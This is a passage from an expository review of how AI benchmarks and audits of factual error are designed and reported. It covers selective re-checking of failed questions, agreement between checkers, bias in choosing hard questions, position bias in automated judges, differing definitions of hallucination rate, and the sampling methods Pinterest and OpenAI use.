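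GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the corrected test. The seven models in the main results stayed in the same order, except that two models no longer tied. The original test therefore ranked these models fairly well, even though it measured their accuracy poorly. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when they looked for faults, so some corrections may favour the answers models tend to give.

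### Why re-checking only failures is misleading

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-check six tests. For the first four in the table, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. For the last two, they checked questions regardless of the model's answers. The last column shows the model's score before and after the corrections.

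| Test | Re-checked | Question or key faulty | Marking faulty | Model wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47% → 79% |
| PHYBench | 56 of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 27% → 90% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13% → 95% |
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83% → 92% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 of 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61% → 87% |
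| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32% → 88% |

Of the 250 questions that the model failed in the first four tests, 143 (57%) were faulty or had a faulty answer key. Across all 502 questions, at least 28% had one of these faults, but the exact rate is unknown because nobody re-checked the 252 questions that the model passed.

Checking only failures can also inflate the corrected score. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 valid questions correctly, and overly strict reviewers wrongly reject a fifth of the questions they check. If they check only the 200 failures, they will remove 40 questions and the score will rise to 83.3%. If they check all 1,000, they will remove about 200 and the score will stay near 80%.

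This bias cannot explain most of the increase in the physics scores. On PHYBench, the marking program gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the key had the equivalent √6P/18. The score on CMT-Benchmark also rose by 26 points, although experts had reviewed every question. The CritPt result is harder to interpret because the official answers were not public. Reviewers derived their own, and they could use AI tools if they verified the results. If a tool led a reviewer into a mistake that GPT-5.6 Sol also made, the corrected score would be too high.

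Checking the questions that models fail first is an efficient way to clean up a test. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test of questions about long documents, corrects questions that one system answered confidently but wrongly according to the key. The paper acknowledges that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured" and that a uniform random audit would establish it. For *Jais 3*, three AI models that could see the official answers reviewed questions that at least one strong model had failed. The CEOS protocol advises against automated reference labels, and models that share a misconception could agree to remove a sound question.

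Researchers can target suspicious questions and still estimate a test's overall error rate if they also check a random sample of the rest. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a statistical model of test results to flag questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. If the method flagged 5% of a test's questions, the stratified estimate would be 0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.03, or 6.9%, and about two-fifths of the faulty questions would be unflagged.

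A random re-check can also be too narrow. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, six people checked 150 questions chosen without using any model's responses. They found one faulty question (0.7%), but they assumed the source facts were correct, so the figure covers only mistakes in how the questions were built.

### How often checkers agree

For Ansari and colleagues, two physicists classified each of 196 failed questions by whether the question, the marking or the model was at fault. They agreed on 71%, and a third review settled the other 56. This task is harder than judging an ordinary claim, but the reviewers could all see a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have made them agree more often than they would have without it.

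*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) compared an automated checker with crowdworkers on about 16,000 claims from long answers, and the two disagreed on 28%. The researchers re-checked 100 random disagreements and sided with the automated checker in 76. Some of the disagreements arose because the crowdworkers had used Wikipedia, while the checker could search the web. By the researchers' standard, roughly a fifth of the human labels were wrong. An audit with labels of that quality could not certify an accuracy of 95%.

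Checkers also disagree about what counts as a claim. For *PaperAnchor* (2026), a study of numbers that AI writers add to research papers, two Claude models independently checked 300 numbers drawn at random from 1,192. They agreed that 193 were correct and 13 were wrong, and they disputed nine. At least one model classed each of the other 85 as a setting, a convention or not a claim. The paper reports an error rate of 4% to 7%, depending on how the disputed numbers are counted. Leaving out the 85 would raise it to between 6% and 10%. Both checkers were models, so the result shows how much the rules for counting claims matter, but not how well people would agree.

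Studies use incompatible rules for claims that nobody can settle. Norman and colleagues count unverified statements as hallucinations. Zhai and colleagues put uncertain questions in a separate set, while Ansari and colleagues drop those they cannot repair. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* keeps the original answers to about 95 questions where a capable system disagreed but nobody could prove the original answer wrong.

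How auditors count claims that checkers cannot settle can change the measured error rate more than sampling error does. Suppose checkers find 900 true claims, 40 false ones and 60 that they cannot settle. The error rate is 10% if auditors count the unsettled claims as false, 4.3% if they drop them and 4% if they count them as true.

### A response design for text

Auditors should fix the following rules before anyone starts checking, and test them on a few dozen claims that are not in the sample.

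The rules should list the acceptable sources for each kind of claim, such as official registers for company facts and current clinical guidelines for treatments. Checkers should look beyond the page the assistant cited, because a false page would otherwise mislead them too. They should also record the evidence for each label. When Norman and colleagues pressed a physician to name the sources behind some medical answers, the physician replied "med school", so experts may need help with this.

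Checkers should judge each claim by what was known when the assistant made it. If a journal retracts a study a week after an assistant described it accurately, the claim still counts as correct. Auditors who want to know whether old answers are still safe to use can set a later cut-off date, but they should report the resulting accuracy figure separately.

**Blind labelling.** Checkers should not see the automated judge's verdict, the name of the assistant or another checker's label. In an audit for *PaperAnchor*, the auditors could read the writers' notes on how they had calculated their numbers. A later blind audit rejected 17 of the 40 errors those auditors had reported. The people who re-labelled two sets of logic problems for *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) could not see the tested models' outputs. This is the right rule for an answer key, but someone who checks an assistant's claim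 has to read it, and usually the text around it, to know what it means.

A second person should independently label a random subsample. If two equally good checkers make independent mistakes and disagree on 10% of claims, each is wrong about 5% of the time. That error rate is far too high for auditing a system that is wrong 2% of the time, so the auditors would need to double-label every claim or find better checkers. The 5% is a minimum, because the calculation misses mistakes that both checkers make.

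When the two checkers disagree about a label, they should first exchange evidence. If that doesn't settle it, a third person should decide. Claims that remain unsettled stay in the sample under a separate label. The auditors should publish the original labels as well as the final ones.

Auditors can save work by re-checking "false" labels more often than "true" ones, but they still need to check some of the "true" ones. Re-checking only the claims marked false can only lower an assistant's estimated error rate, just as re-checking only failed questions can only raise a model's score. For example, one checker might label 48 of 600 randomly drawn claims false and 552 true. If a more careful review of all 48 finds that 12 are true, the estimated error rate falls from 8% to 6%. If reviewers also examine a random 150 of the 552 "true" labels and find two false claims, each of those represents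 3.68 claims, so the estimate becomes (36 + 7.4)/600, or 7.2%.

### Claims with no settled truth value

Some claims may have no correct label, however carefully they are checked. Norman and colleagues contrast who can register to vote in Arizona, which is set by law, with medical diagnosis, where doctors often cannot reach a single conclusion before treatment begins. Land found test questions with no single defensible answer. If experts with the same evidence disagree about whether a treatment is "effective", a majority vote produces a label but doesn't settle the question.

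Part of this problem is vagueness, which rules can reduce. When a pixel is half forest and half grass, for example, map makers may define forest as tree cover above 70%. Nearly every pixel then has a definite label, although labellers still struggle near the threshold. Auditors can decide that "effective" means "recommended in current guidelines", but the audit then measures agreement with guidelines, and the report should say so. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* notes that earlier work offers no standard criteria for ambiguity and that other choices may be equally defensible.

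In other cases the claim has a definite answer, but the checkers lack the expertise to find it. Zhai and colleagues marked questions as uncertain for several reasons, including a lack of specialist knowledge. They could not settle the answers to roughly two-thirds of the physics questions that failed their first stage. The physicists who worked with Ansari and colleagues reviewed 98 physics questions from the same test and reached a verdict on every one, including some verdicts that the question had no single answer.

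Statistics cannot remove the genuine disagreement that remains among experts. Latent class analysis, which the CEOS protocol mentions, can estimate error rates from several people's labels without a trusted reference, but it assumes that each unit has a true class, which is the point in dispute.

An audit can still give a useful figure if auditors certify only what the checkers could establish. If the allowed sources contradict 0.5% of an assistant's claims and cannot settle another 3%, auditors with a large enough sample could certify that those sources contradict fewer than 1% of the claims, but not that at least 99% of the claims are true.

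## Surveys of how benchmarks are built and reported

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still be a poor guide to accuracy in use, because its questions may differ from the ones users ask. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how researchers choose benchmark questions and what they report about the scores. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini to 522, and human reviewers to 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

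Many benchmarks combined several ways of choosing questions:

| How researchers chose the questions | Used at all | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: picked strategically from a defined range of tasks | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: kept whatever met set rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: took data that were readily available | 39.3% or 27.0% | 12.3% |
| Random: drew at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% | 7.0% |

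Bean and colleagues give two different totals for the share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling. In their results section, they report that 12.3% used it exclusively and another 27.0% used it in part, which adds up to 39.3%. In their recommendations, they give the total as 27.0%.

The figure for random sampling includes draws from any collection that the researchers had defined. In one test, for example, models rewrote informal passages drawn from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, as academic prose. A random sample of those passages can represent the collection, but not the writing that users bring to a chatbot.

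Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that relies on this figure, cautions that this does not mean every reported difference is noise, but readers cannot tell which ones are without error bars.

The reviewers' labels were also imperfect. Two reviewers coded 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was a moderate 0.524. On a yes/no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. If both reviewers made independent mistakes equally often, each would be wrong about 14% of the time, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would lower the 16.0% to about 3%. The actual error rate on this question was probably much lower, because a confidence interval is easier to spot than a contested definition. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

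### Surveys from 2026

No review from 2026 appears to have repeated these questions for newer benchmarks, but several have measured related practices. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 628 papers from 2024 to 2026 using five search queries fixed in advance, then drew a random sample of 320. Of these, 227 used an automated judge to compare AI systems. A language model coded what each paper disclosed:

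| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of test questions | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of the order in which the judge saw answers | 15.9% |

The caption of Anand's table gives the number of papers as 92, but only 227 fits the percentages. One of them is 45.8%, which is 104 out of 227 but can't be produced by any whole number out of 92. With 227 papers, the simple formula gives a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. Mistakes in coding the papers may matter more, since Anand's summary gives the share reporting any uncertainty as between 46% and 67%.

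The rise from 16.0% to at least 45.8% does not show that practice improved, because the surveys covered different kinds of papers and Anand's criterion could be met by reporting a standard deviation. Bean and colleagues looked at papers introducing benchmarks, while Anand looked at more recent papers that used an automated judge to compare systems.

*Typed Decision Models* (2026), a smaller audit of early research on one new class of model, found a similar share. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 12 gave no confidence interval or significance test for their main results. At least seven made choices about the method, measure or threshold after seeing results. In one case, repeated changes to the input raised a correlation with video quality from 0.576 to 0.797. A confidence interval around the final figure would not account for the earlier attempts.

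Missing details also make scores hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Some of these details may exist outside the database. Both the developer and an outside party had tested 180 of the model-benchmark pairs. For these pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outside parties' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

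For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Chance could explain some of these gaps, because the comparison ignores sampling error, but different evaluation settings could explain others.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, may be documented even less well. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scores papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations. Eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and four older question-and-answer tests averaged 0.66. The papers were few and were chosen because they were well known, so the averages are weak evidence about the field.

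### Sampling design: convenient and difficult questions

Benchmark makers usually start with questions they already have or can write, unlike map assessors, who draw pixels at random from a defined region. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score does not predict how well it will do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

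Many test makers also choose questions because models get them wrong. A test is saturated when leading models answer nearly everything correctly, so their scores no longer distinguish them. For SimpleQA, OpenAI's trainers wrote questions, most of which GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had to answer incorrectly. The difficulty depended on the models working from memory. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1% with web search, close to the highest score possible given the test's faulty questions.

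HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming. Its developers looked for subjects that rarely appear in training data. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. If only a tenth of users' research questions concern papers in the less-cited group, that group's share of the test is five times too large. Auditors could correct for this if they knew what share of users' questions concern each group and had an error rate for each, but they would still need to assume that the test's questions resemble users' questions within each group.

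The choice of questions can greatly change an error rate. Fan and colleagues report that the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate can fall to around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects, even without web search. On HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking without search had a rate of 64.8%. With web access, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of under 1% on OpenAI's realistic prompts but 38.2% on HalluHard. The tests also define hallucination differently. HalluHard counts a claim as hallucinated if the cited source does not support it, even if the claim is true. None of these tests measures the error rate across all of the models' users.

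Questions can be selected for model failure even when they look easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. They first gave each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one attempt failed. They then wrote variants of each question, which at least one of seven models had to get wrong. When they later cut one variant from each group, they usually removed the one that models answered correctly most often, unless a reviewer had found a fault in another.

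This effect can be strong. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions. On 9,000 of them, every model has a 0.1% chance of error at each attempt, and on the other 1,000 it has a 10% chance. The overall error rate is about 1.1%. If a test maker gives every question to five models four times and keeps those with any failure, about 180 of the easier questions and 880 of the harder ones will remain. A new model with the same chances of error would get 8.3% of this test wrong.

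The selection also affected the human scores. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least three had solved, then removed ambiguous or faulty ones. Human accuracy was 80.3% on all the candidates and 90.8% on the 136 that remained. The second figure comes from the same answers used to select the questions, so part of the increase is luck, and new volunteers would probably score lower. Kelly and colleagues warn against comparing human accuracy on the full set with model accuracy on the final set, partly because they wrote every candidate to make models fail.

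A model's score can also fall because the test maker changes the questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which filters questions to keep them difficult for leading models. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. The firm notes on its page that the models had not become less accurate.

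### Response design: how the answers are marked

The map standard calls for careful, blind human labels, but most benchmarks score answers against an answer key. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some questions, 17.1% used an automated judge, and 13.0% used human ratings.

Automated judges can be swayed by factors unrelated to quality, such as the order in which answers appear. Anand asked four judges to compare 12 systems' answers with those of a fixed rival, and repeated every comparison with the order reversed. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, a difference larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this kind. Showing each pair in both orders largely removes the bias, but few papers in Anand's survey reported controlling for it.

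*Humanity's First Exam* has short answers that are easier to mark, but its check on the marking did not cover answers marked correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked all 58,752 answers from 18 models. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed answers that Gemini had marked wrong and estimated that only 3% were potentially correct. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had an error rate of 2.2%. If just 1% of its answers marked correct were actually wrong, the true rate would be 3.2%.

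### Analysis: differences that may be noise

The map standard also requires standard errors that fit the way assessors drew the sample. HalluHard's main results have no error bars, which makes it hard to tell whether differences between them are due to sampling error. For example, on legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 28.8% with low reasoning effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Fan and colleagues conclude that more reasoning does not consistently reduce hallucination.

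Each rate comes from about 1,450 claims. If those claims were independent, the 4.7-point gap between low and medium effort would exceed its margin of error of about 3.4 points. But the claims came from only 100 conversations, with up to 15 from each. If claims in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would grow to about 5.2 points, and the gap could be due to chance. Both settings started from the same questions, so a paired analysis might narrow the margin, but it would require the results for each conversation.

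Kelly and colleagues handled clustering better. They wrote similar questions in groups of four and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole groups. They also used Wilson intervals where a model had a perfect score.

Error bars that allow only for the choice of questions can still be too narrow when an automated judge gives marks. One judge may like a particular system's style more than another judge does, and that preference carries over from question to question. Anand separates the sources of error in a comparison between systems, which for a single run can be written as

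error variance = A/q + B/j + C/(q × j)

q is the number of questions and j the number of judges. A measures how much the systems' relative scores change between questions, B how much they change between judges, and C is the remaining variation. The second term does not contain q, so adding questions cannot reduce it.

Anand estimated these terms by having nine judges score answers from 42 systems on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. With one judge and 30 questions, two systems had to differ by 0.63 points on a five-point scale before the difference was larger than its margin of error. Using all 80 questions lowered this only to 0.54. The 17 published improvements on MT-Bench that Anand found were all below 0.54 points on the same scale, with a median of 0.17.

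The improvements may be real, but a single judge of this kind could not establish them. Anand's panel deliberately included a weak judge and used general scoring instructions that were less precise than MT-Bench's. On matched questions, switching to MT-Bench's instructions lowered the detectable difference from 0.61 to 0.56 points, still more than three times the median improvement. Asking judges to choose between two answers made them agree far more about which systems were better, so B almost disappeared. Even then, 37 of the 53 published gains in win rate were smaller than Anand's margin of error for one judge.

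### What a "hallucination rate" is a share of

Two tests can use the same name for different fractions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The "hallucination rate" excludes correct answers from its denominator, so it measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not give a right one. Someone using the model would probably take it to mean the share of all answers that are wrong.

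The page lists Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, with a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, the highest of any model. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If c is the share of questions answered correctly and w the share answered incorrectly, then

c − w = 0.54 and w = 0.11 × (1 − c)

Solving these gives c = 0.65/1.11, or about 59%, and w of about 4.6%. The same page lists Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, as answering 68% of questions correctly with a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% incorrectly.

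| Measure | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, share of all questions | 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect, share of all questions | 4.6% | 22% |
| Partial or not attempted | 37% | 10% |
| Incorrect, share of correct and incorrect answers | 7% | 24% |
| Incorrect, share of questions not answered correctly ("hallucination rate") | 11% | 69% |

Gemini 4 Carbon does better on all three error rates, but they measure different things. A user deciding how far to trust a definite answer needs the 7% or 24% figure, while a developer studying how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer needs the 11% or 69% figure. None of these figures applies to ordinary use, because the questions are deliberately hard.

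The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 20% (10 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly). If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it will answer 80 correctly and still get 10 wrong, but its hallucination rate will be 50% (10 of 20).

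Artificial Analysis (2025) reasonably argued in its launch article for measuring wrong guesses separately, because giving credit for correct answers without penalising wrong ones encourages models to attempt every question. But readers can easily mistake the resulting hallucination rate for the share of all responses that are wrong. In late 2025 The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and correctly explained that the denominator was the questions the model had not answered correctly. It had answered 54% of the questions correctly, so about 40% of its responses were wrong. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, presented accuracy and hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis as showing "what users encounter in real-world deployments".

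HalluHard averages rates that have different denominators, counting claims in three subjects but whole responses in programming. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had hallucination rates of 35.6% in law, 52.6% in research, 48.8% in medicine and 15.8% in programming, and the published 38.2% is the unweighted average of the four. That average is neither a share of claims nor a share of responses, so the separate figures are more useful.

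### What benchmark scores can support

Many of these objections matter less if the aim is to rank models or track progress. A developer who runs every question on a fixed list has no sampling error for that list. Anyone else can run the same questions on another model, which they could not do with an audit of private conversations.

Testers also need fewer questions to tell strong models apart when the questions are hard. If one model were wrong on 1% of ordinary questions and another on 2%, a tester would need about 2,300 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. If the models were wrong on 20% and 40% of a harder set, about 80 questions per model would be enough.

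Anand tested a related idea by selecting the questions on which a separate judge's scores varied most between systems. Differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variation in scores on these questions, compared with about 4.5% on MT-Bench. A random sample of users' questions would probably include many that every good model answers well. Such questions are needed to estimate accuracy in use but add little to a ranking.

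Rankings can also stay much the same on new questions of the same kind. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its Omniscience questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the scores do not depend much on which questions the firm made public. The comparison doesn't show how the models would rank on easier questions, since the firm filtered both sets for difficulty.

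The defence therefore covers claims such as "model A scored higher than model B on this test" and "this year's models do better on these questions than last year's". With suitable error bars, it can also cover claims about similar questions, but not about a product's error rate in use. Claims about progress require the questions to stay the same, so scores from before and after Artificial Analysis removed its easy questions are not comparable.

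A benchmark's ranking may not hold for users whose needs differ from its mix of questions. *Humanity's First Exam* groups similar questions in fours and measures how often a model answers every question in a group correctly on all four attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% overall and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 68.9%, but on mathematical and algorithmic questions Gemini scored 93.3% and Claude 83.3%. Claude led overall largely because it scored higher on vision questions, which make up 51 of the 136 groups. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that some of these gaps may be due to chance, but someone who never uploads images could reasonably prefer the lower-ranked model.

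Selecting questions that models got wrong can also distort the ranking. Suppose models A and B are each wrong on 5% of questions and share 40% of their errors. If a test contains only questions that A got wrong, A will score zero and B will score 60%, though they are equally accurate. Kelly and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting questions with models older than the 18 in their main results, but newer models from the same developers may still share some of the older models' weaknesses.

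### How often map makers follow their own standard

Map makers have had guidance on accuracy assessment for decades, but many do not follow it. *Trends in Remote Sensing Accuracy Assessment Approaches in the Context of Natural Resources* (Morales-Barquero et al., 2019) reviewed 282 mapping papers from 1998 to 2017. Only 54% used a probability sample for their reference data, and for about 11% the reviewers could not tell how the researchers had chosen the data. A confusion matrix appeared in 56% of the papers, but just 14% gave confidence intervals for overall accuracy, close to the 16.0% of benchmark papers that reported any uncertainty or statistical test.

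The reviewers considered only 32% of the assessments reproducible, meaning that each had a probability sample, a complete confusion matrix and an adequate description of the reference data. About half of the papers from 2012 onwards still reported kappa. Most of the review period came before Olofsson and colleagues published their recommendations in a journal in 2014, so the review cannot show how much those recommendations changed practice. The 2025 CEOS protocol still describes many published maps as falling short.

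Cost is one reason benchmark makers reuse old exams or write questions by hand. Czaplewski (2003), in *Accuracy assessment of maps of forest condition*, describes projects that save money in the same way, by checking convenient sites or letting experts pick sites they believe are representative. These methods produce a confusion matrix, but Czaplewski recommends only probability sampling.

Map makers used random selection more often than benchmark makers did (54% compared with 17.1%), although the categories are not identical. One likely reason for the difference is that a finished map is already a complete list of the pixels to sample from, while benchmark makers have no such list of questions.

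## Audits of systems in use

Companies that run online services log what users saw, so they have a complete list to sample from. Pinterest has published the fullest account of an audit based on such logs. The audit measures whether pictures and videos break the site's rules, not whether statements are true, but it uses nearly every part of the design described so far.

### Pinterest's daily sample

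Dobi and colleagues estimate prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. The population is all of that day's views, and the sampling frame is the viewing log, which can cover billions of views of tens of millions of items.

Pinterest's safety models give items a risk score before the audit starts. An item without a score gets the day's median, so that new content stays in the frame. Each item then receives a sampling weight:

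w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here C is the number of views, s is the risk score, and ε is a small constant that keeps every viewed item eligible. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. If both are 1, an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views times its risk score. If γ is 0, the risk scores have no effect.

The computer draws the sample in one pass through the log. For each item it picks a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/w, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with large weights tend to have small results, so they enter the sample more often. The estimate then reverses this preference:

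prevalence = Σ(Cᵢyᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ)

yᵢ is 1 if sampled item i breaks the policy and 0 if it does not, and pᵢ is the item's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Because of this weighting, a poor risk model widens the interval without biasing the estimate. When Pinterest replaces the risk model, staff calculate prevalence with the old and new scores and check that the two results agree within sampling error.

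Using risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each area, which is enough to detect most week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% of the area's average prevalence. The paper's planning formula gives a corresponding daily 95% margin of error of about 7% to 9% of the prevalence. If 0.1% of views broke a rule, a simple random sample of views would need about 600,000 labels for a margin of error of 8% of that prevalence.

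When the risk model gives a violating item a low score, the weights give that item a large influence on the estimate. A violating item with a risk score of 0.01 counts 90 times as much as one with the same number of views and a score of 0.9. Dobi and colleagues warn that a few such items can dominate a day's estimate when violations are very rare, so they keep every sampled item on file for people to inspect.

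### What Pinterest's margin leaves out

A language model labels each sampled item using its images, its text and an expert-reviewed version of the policy, and gives a short reason for each label. Before launch, Pinterest compares the model's labels with experts' labels on a reference set. In these tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, and its F1 score was within about 0.5% of theirs. Staff also send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers to check whether the model's quality has changed.

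Pinterest does not normally use these human labels to correct the published estimate. Dobi and colleagues give the Rogan-Gladen formula as an option but prefer to report a simpler figure and monitor the model's error rates separately. The 95% interval therefore covers sampling error but not labelling error. They report that in many policy areas, labelling decisions and shifts in topic cause more of the day-to-day changes than sampling error does, so a larger sample would not make the figure much more trustworthy.

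Labelling errors can also hide a trend. If half of what the model flags is acceptable, as can happen when violations are rare, removing half of the violating content would lower measured prevalence by only about a quarter. This can happen even with similar accuracy on a reference set, because a reference set with many violations is a poor measure of how often the model flags ordinary pictures by mistake. The people who check part of each day's sample could provide the data to correct the estimate, though its interval would be wider.

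The estimate covers all views on Pinterest in one day, with the language model applying the policy to determine which views are violating. The same sample also supports estimates by country, part of the site and age of content, because Pinterest stores the views in each category for every sampled item. The estimate does not measure how many people were affected, which the paper leaves to future work. If 1% of views are violating, those views could be spread across all users or concentrated among a few.

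Nobody outside Pinterest can check or certify the level either, because the company keeps absolute prevalence confidential. The paper instead reports ratios and a simulation with invented data. The system has run daily for over a year, which shows that probability sampling is practical at this scale.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design that another Pinterest team uses to compare versions of the company's search engine. The team draws paired searches from the two groups in an experiment, stratified by topic and popularity. A model trained on 2.6 million human labels then rates the top 25 results for each search on a five-level scale. With 2,000 searches, stratification cut the standard deviation of the relevance score from 0.184 to 0.096, which improves precision as much as nearly quadrupling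 the sample would. Stratification and larger samples together lowered the smallest detectable change from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less.

The model gave exactly the same rating as people only 73.7% of the time, but many of its errors cancelled out across 25 results. The average error in a search's score, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.005 in the United States and about 0.02 in France and Germany. The error was closer to zero when comparing two versions, because similar errors affected both. Wang and colleagues still use human labels for experiments that change how the search engine ranks relevance, to avoid possible bias. This precaution makes sense because a new ranking model might make the same mistakes as the judge and score well because of them.

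### OpenAI's error rates on realistic prompts

OpenAI has published the best-known factual error rates based on real use. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave its models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A language model with web access then looked for major and minor errors in the answers. OpenAI gives these results:

| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
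|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps show whether a model lowered its error rate by saying less. Both newer models gave fewer correct claims per response than the models they replaced, but the drop is small for gpt-5-thinking and about 13% for gpt-5-main. If the claim rate is pooled across all responses, gpt-5-thinking averaged about one wrong claim per three responses, while o3 averaged slightly more than one per response.

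The audited population is roughly the answers that these models would give to ChatGPT's users. In this part of the card, OpenAI does not explain how it selected the prompts or give a sample size or margin of error. These omissions hardly matter for the largest differences, since the gap between 4.8% and 22.0% would be more than three standard errors even with only 100 independent responses per model. They matter much more to someone who wants to certify that the true rate behind the 4.8% estimate is below 5%.

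The grader's quality is a more serious problem. OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of them. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI staff concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

These results are hard to reconcile if the checked claims were typical. The grader rejected 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims. If people disagreed with it on 25% of such claims, then at least 20.5% of all the claims were ones it accepted and they rejected, so they found far more errors than it did. Perhaps OpenAI deliberately checked a set with many doubtful claims, in which case agreement on ordinary claims would be higher. But the agreement figure alone cannot be used to correct the published rates, because it does not separate wrongly accepted claims from wrongly rejected ones.

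The settings can also differ from ordinary use. At the launch of GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 on ChatGPT queries stripped of identifying details, though it noted that the models used to detect errors may make errors themselves. OpenAI ran the test with maximum reasoning effort and search switched on, so a person using a faster setting may get different results. For later safety tests in *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI chose the lowest reasoning settings because they account for the vast majority of use.

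### From typical prompts to difficult ones

OpenAI's more recent measurements of factual errors no longer aim to describe average use:

| Release | Prompts used to measure factual errors |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative of real conversations |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative of real conversations, with separate results for five topics |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Conversations in which users had flagged errors |
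| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Fact-heavy conversations, user-flagged conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Conversations in which users had flagged errors |

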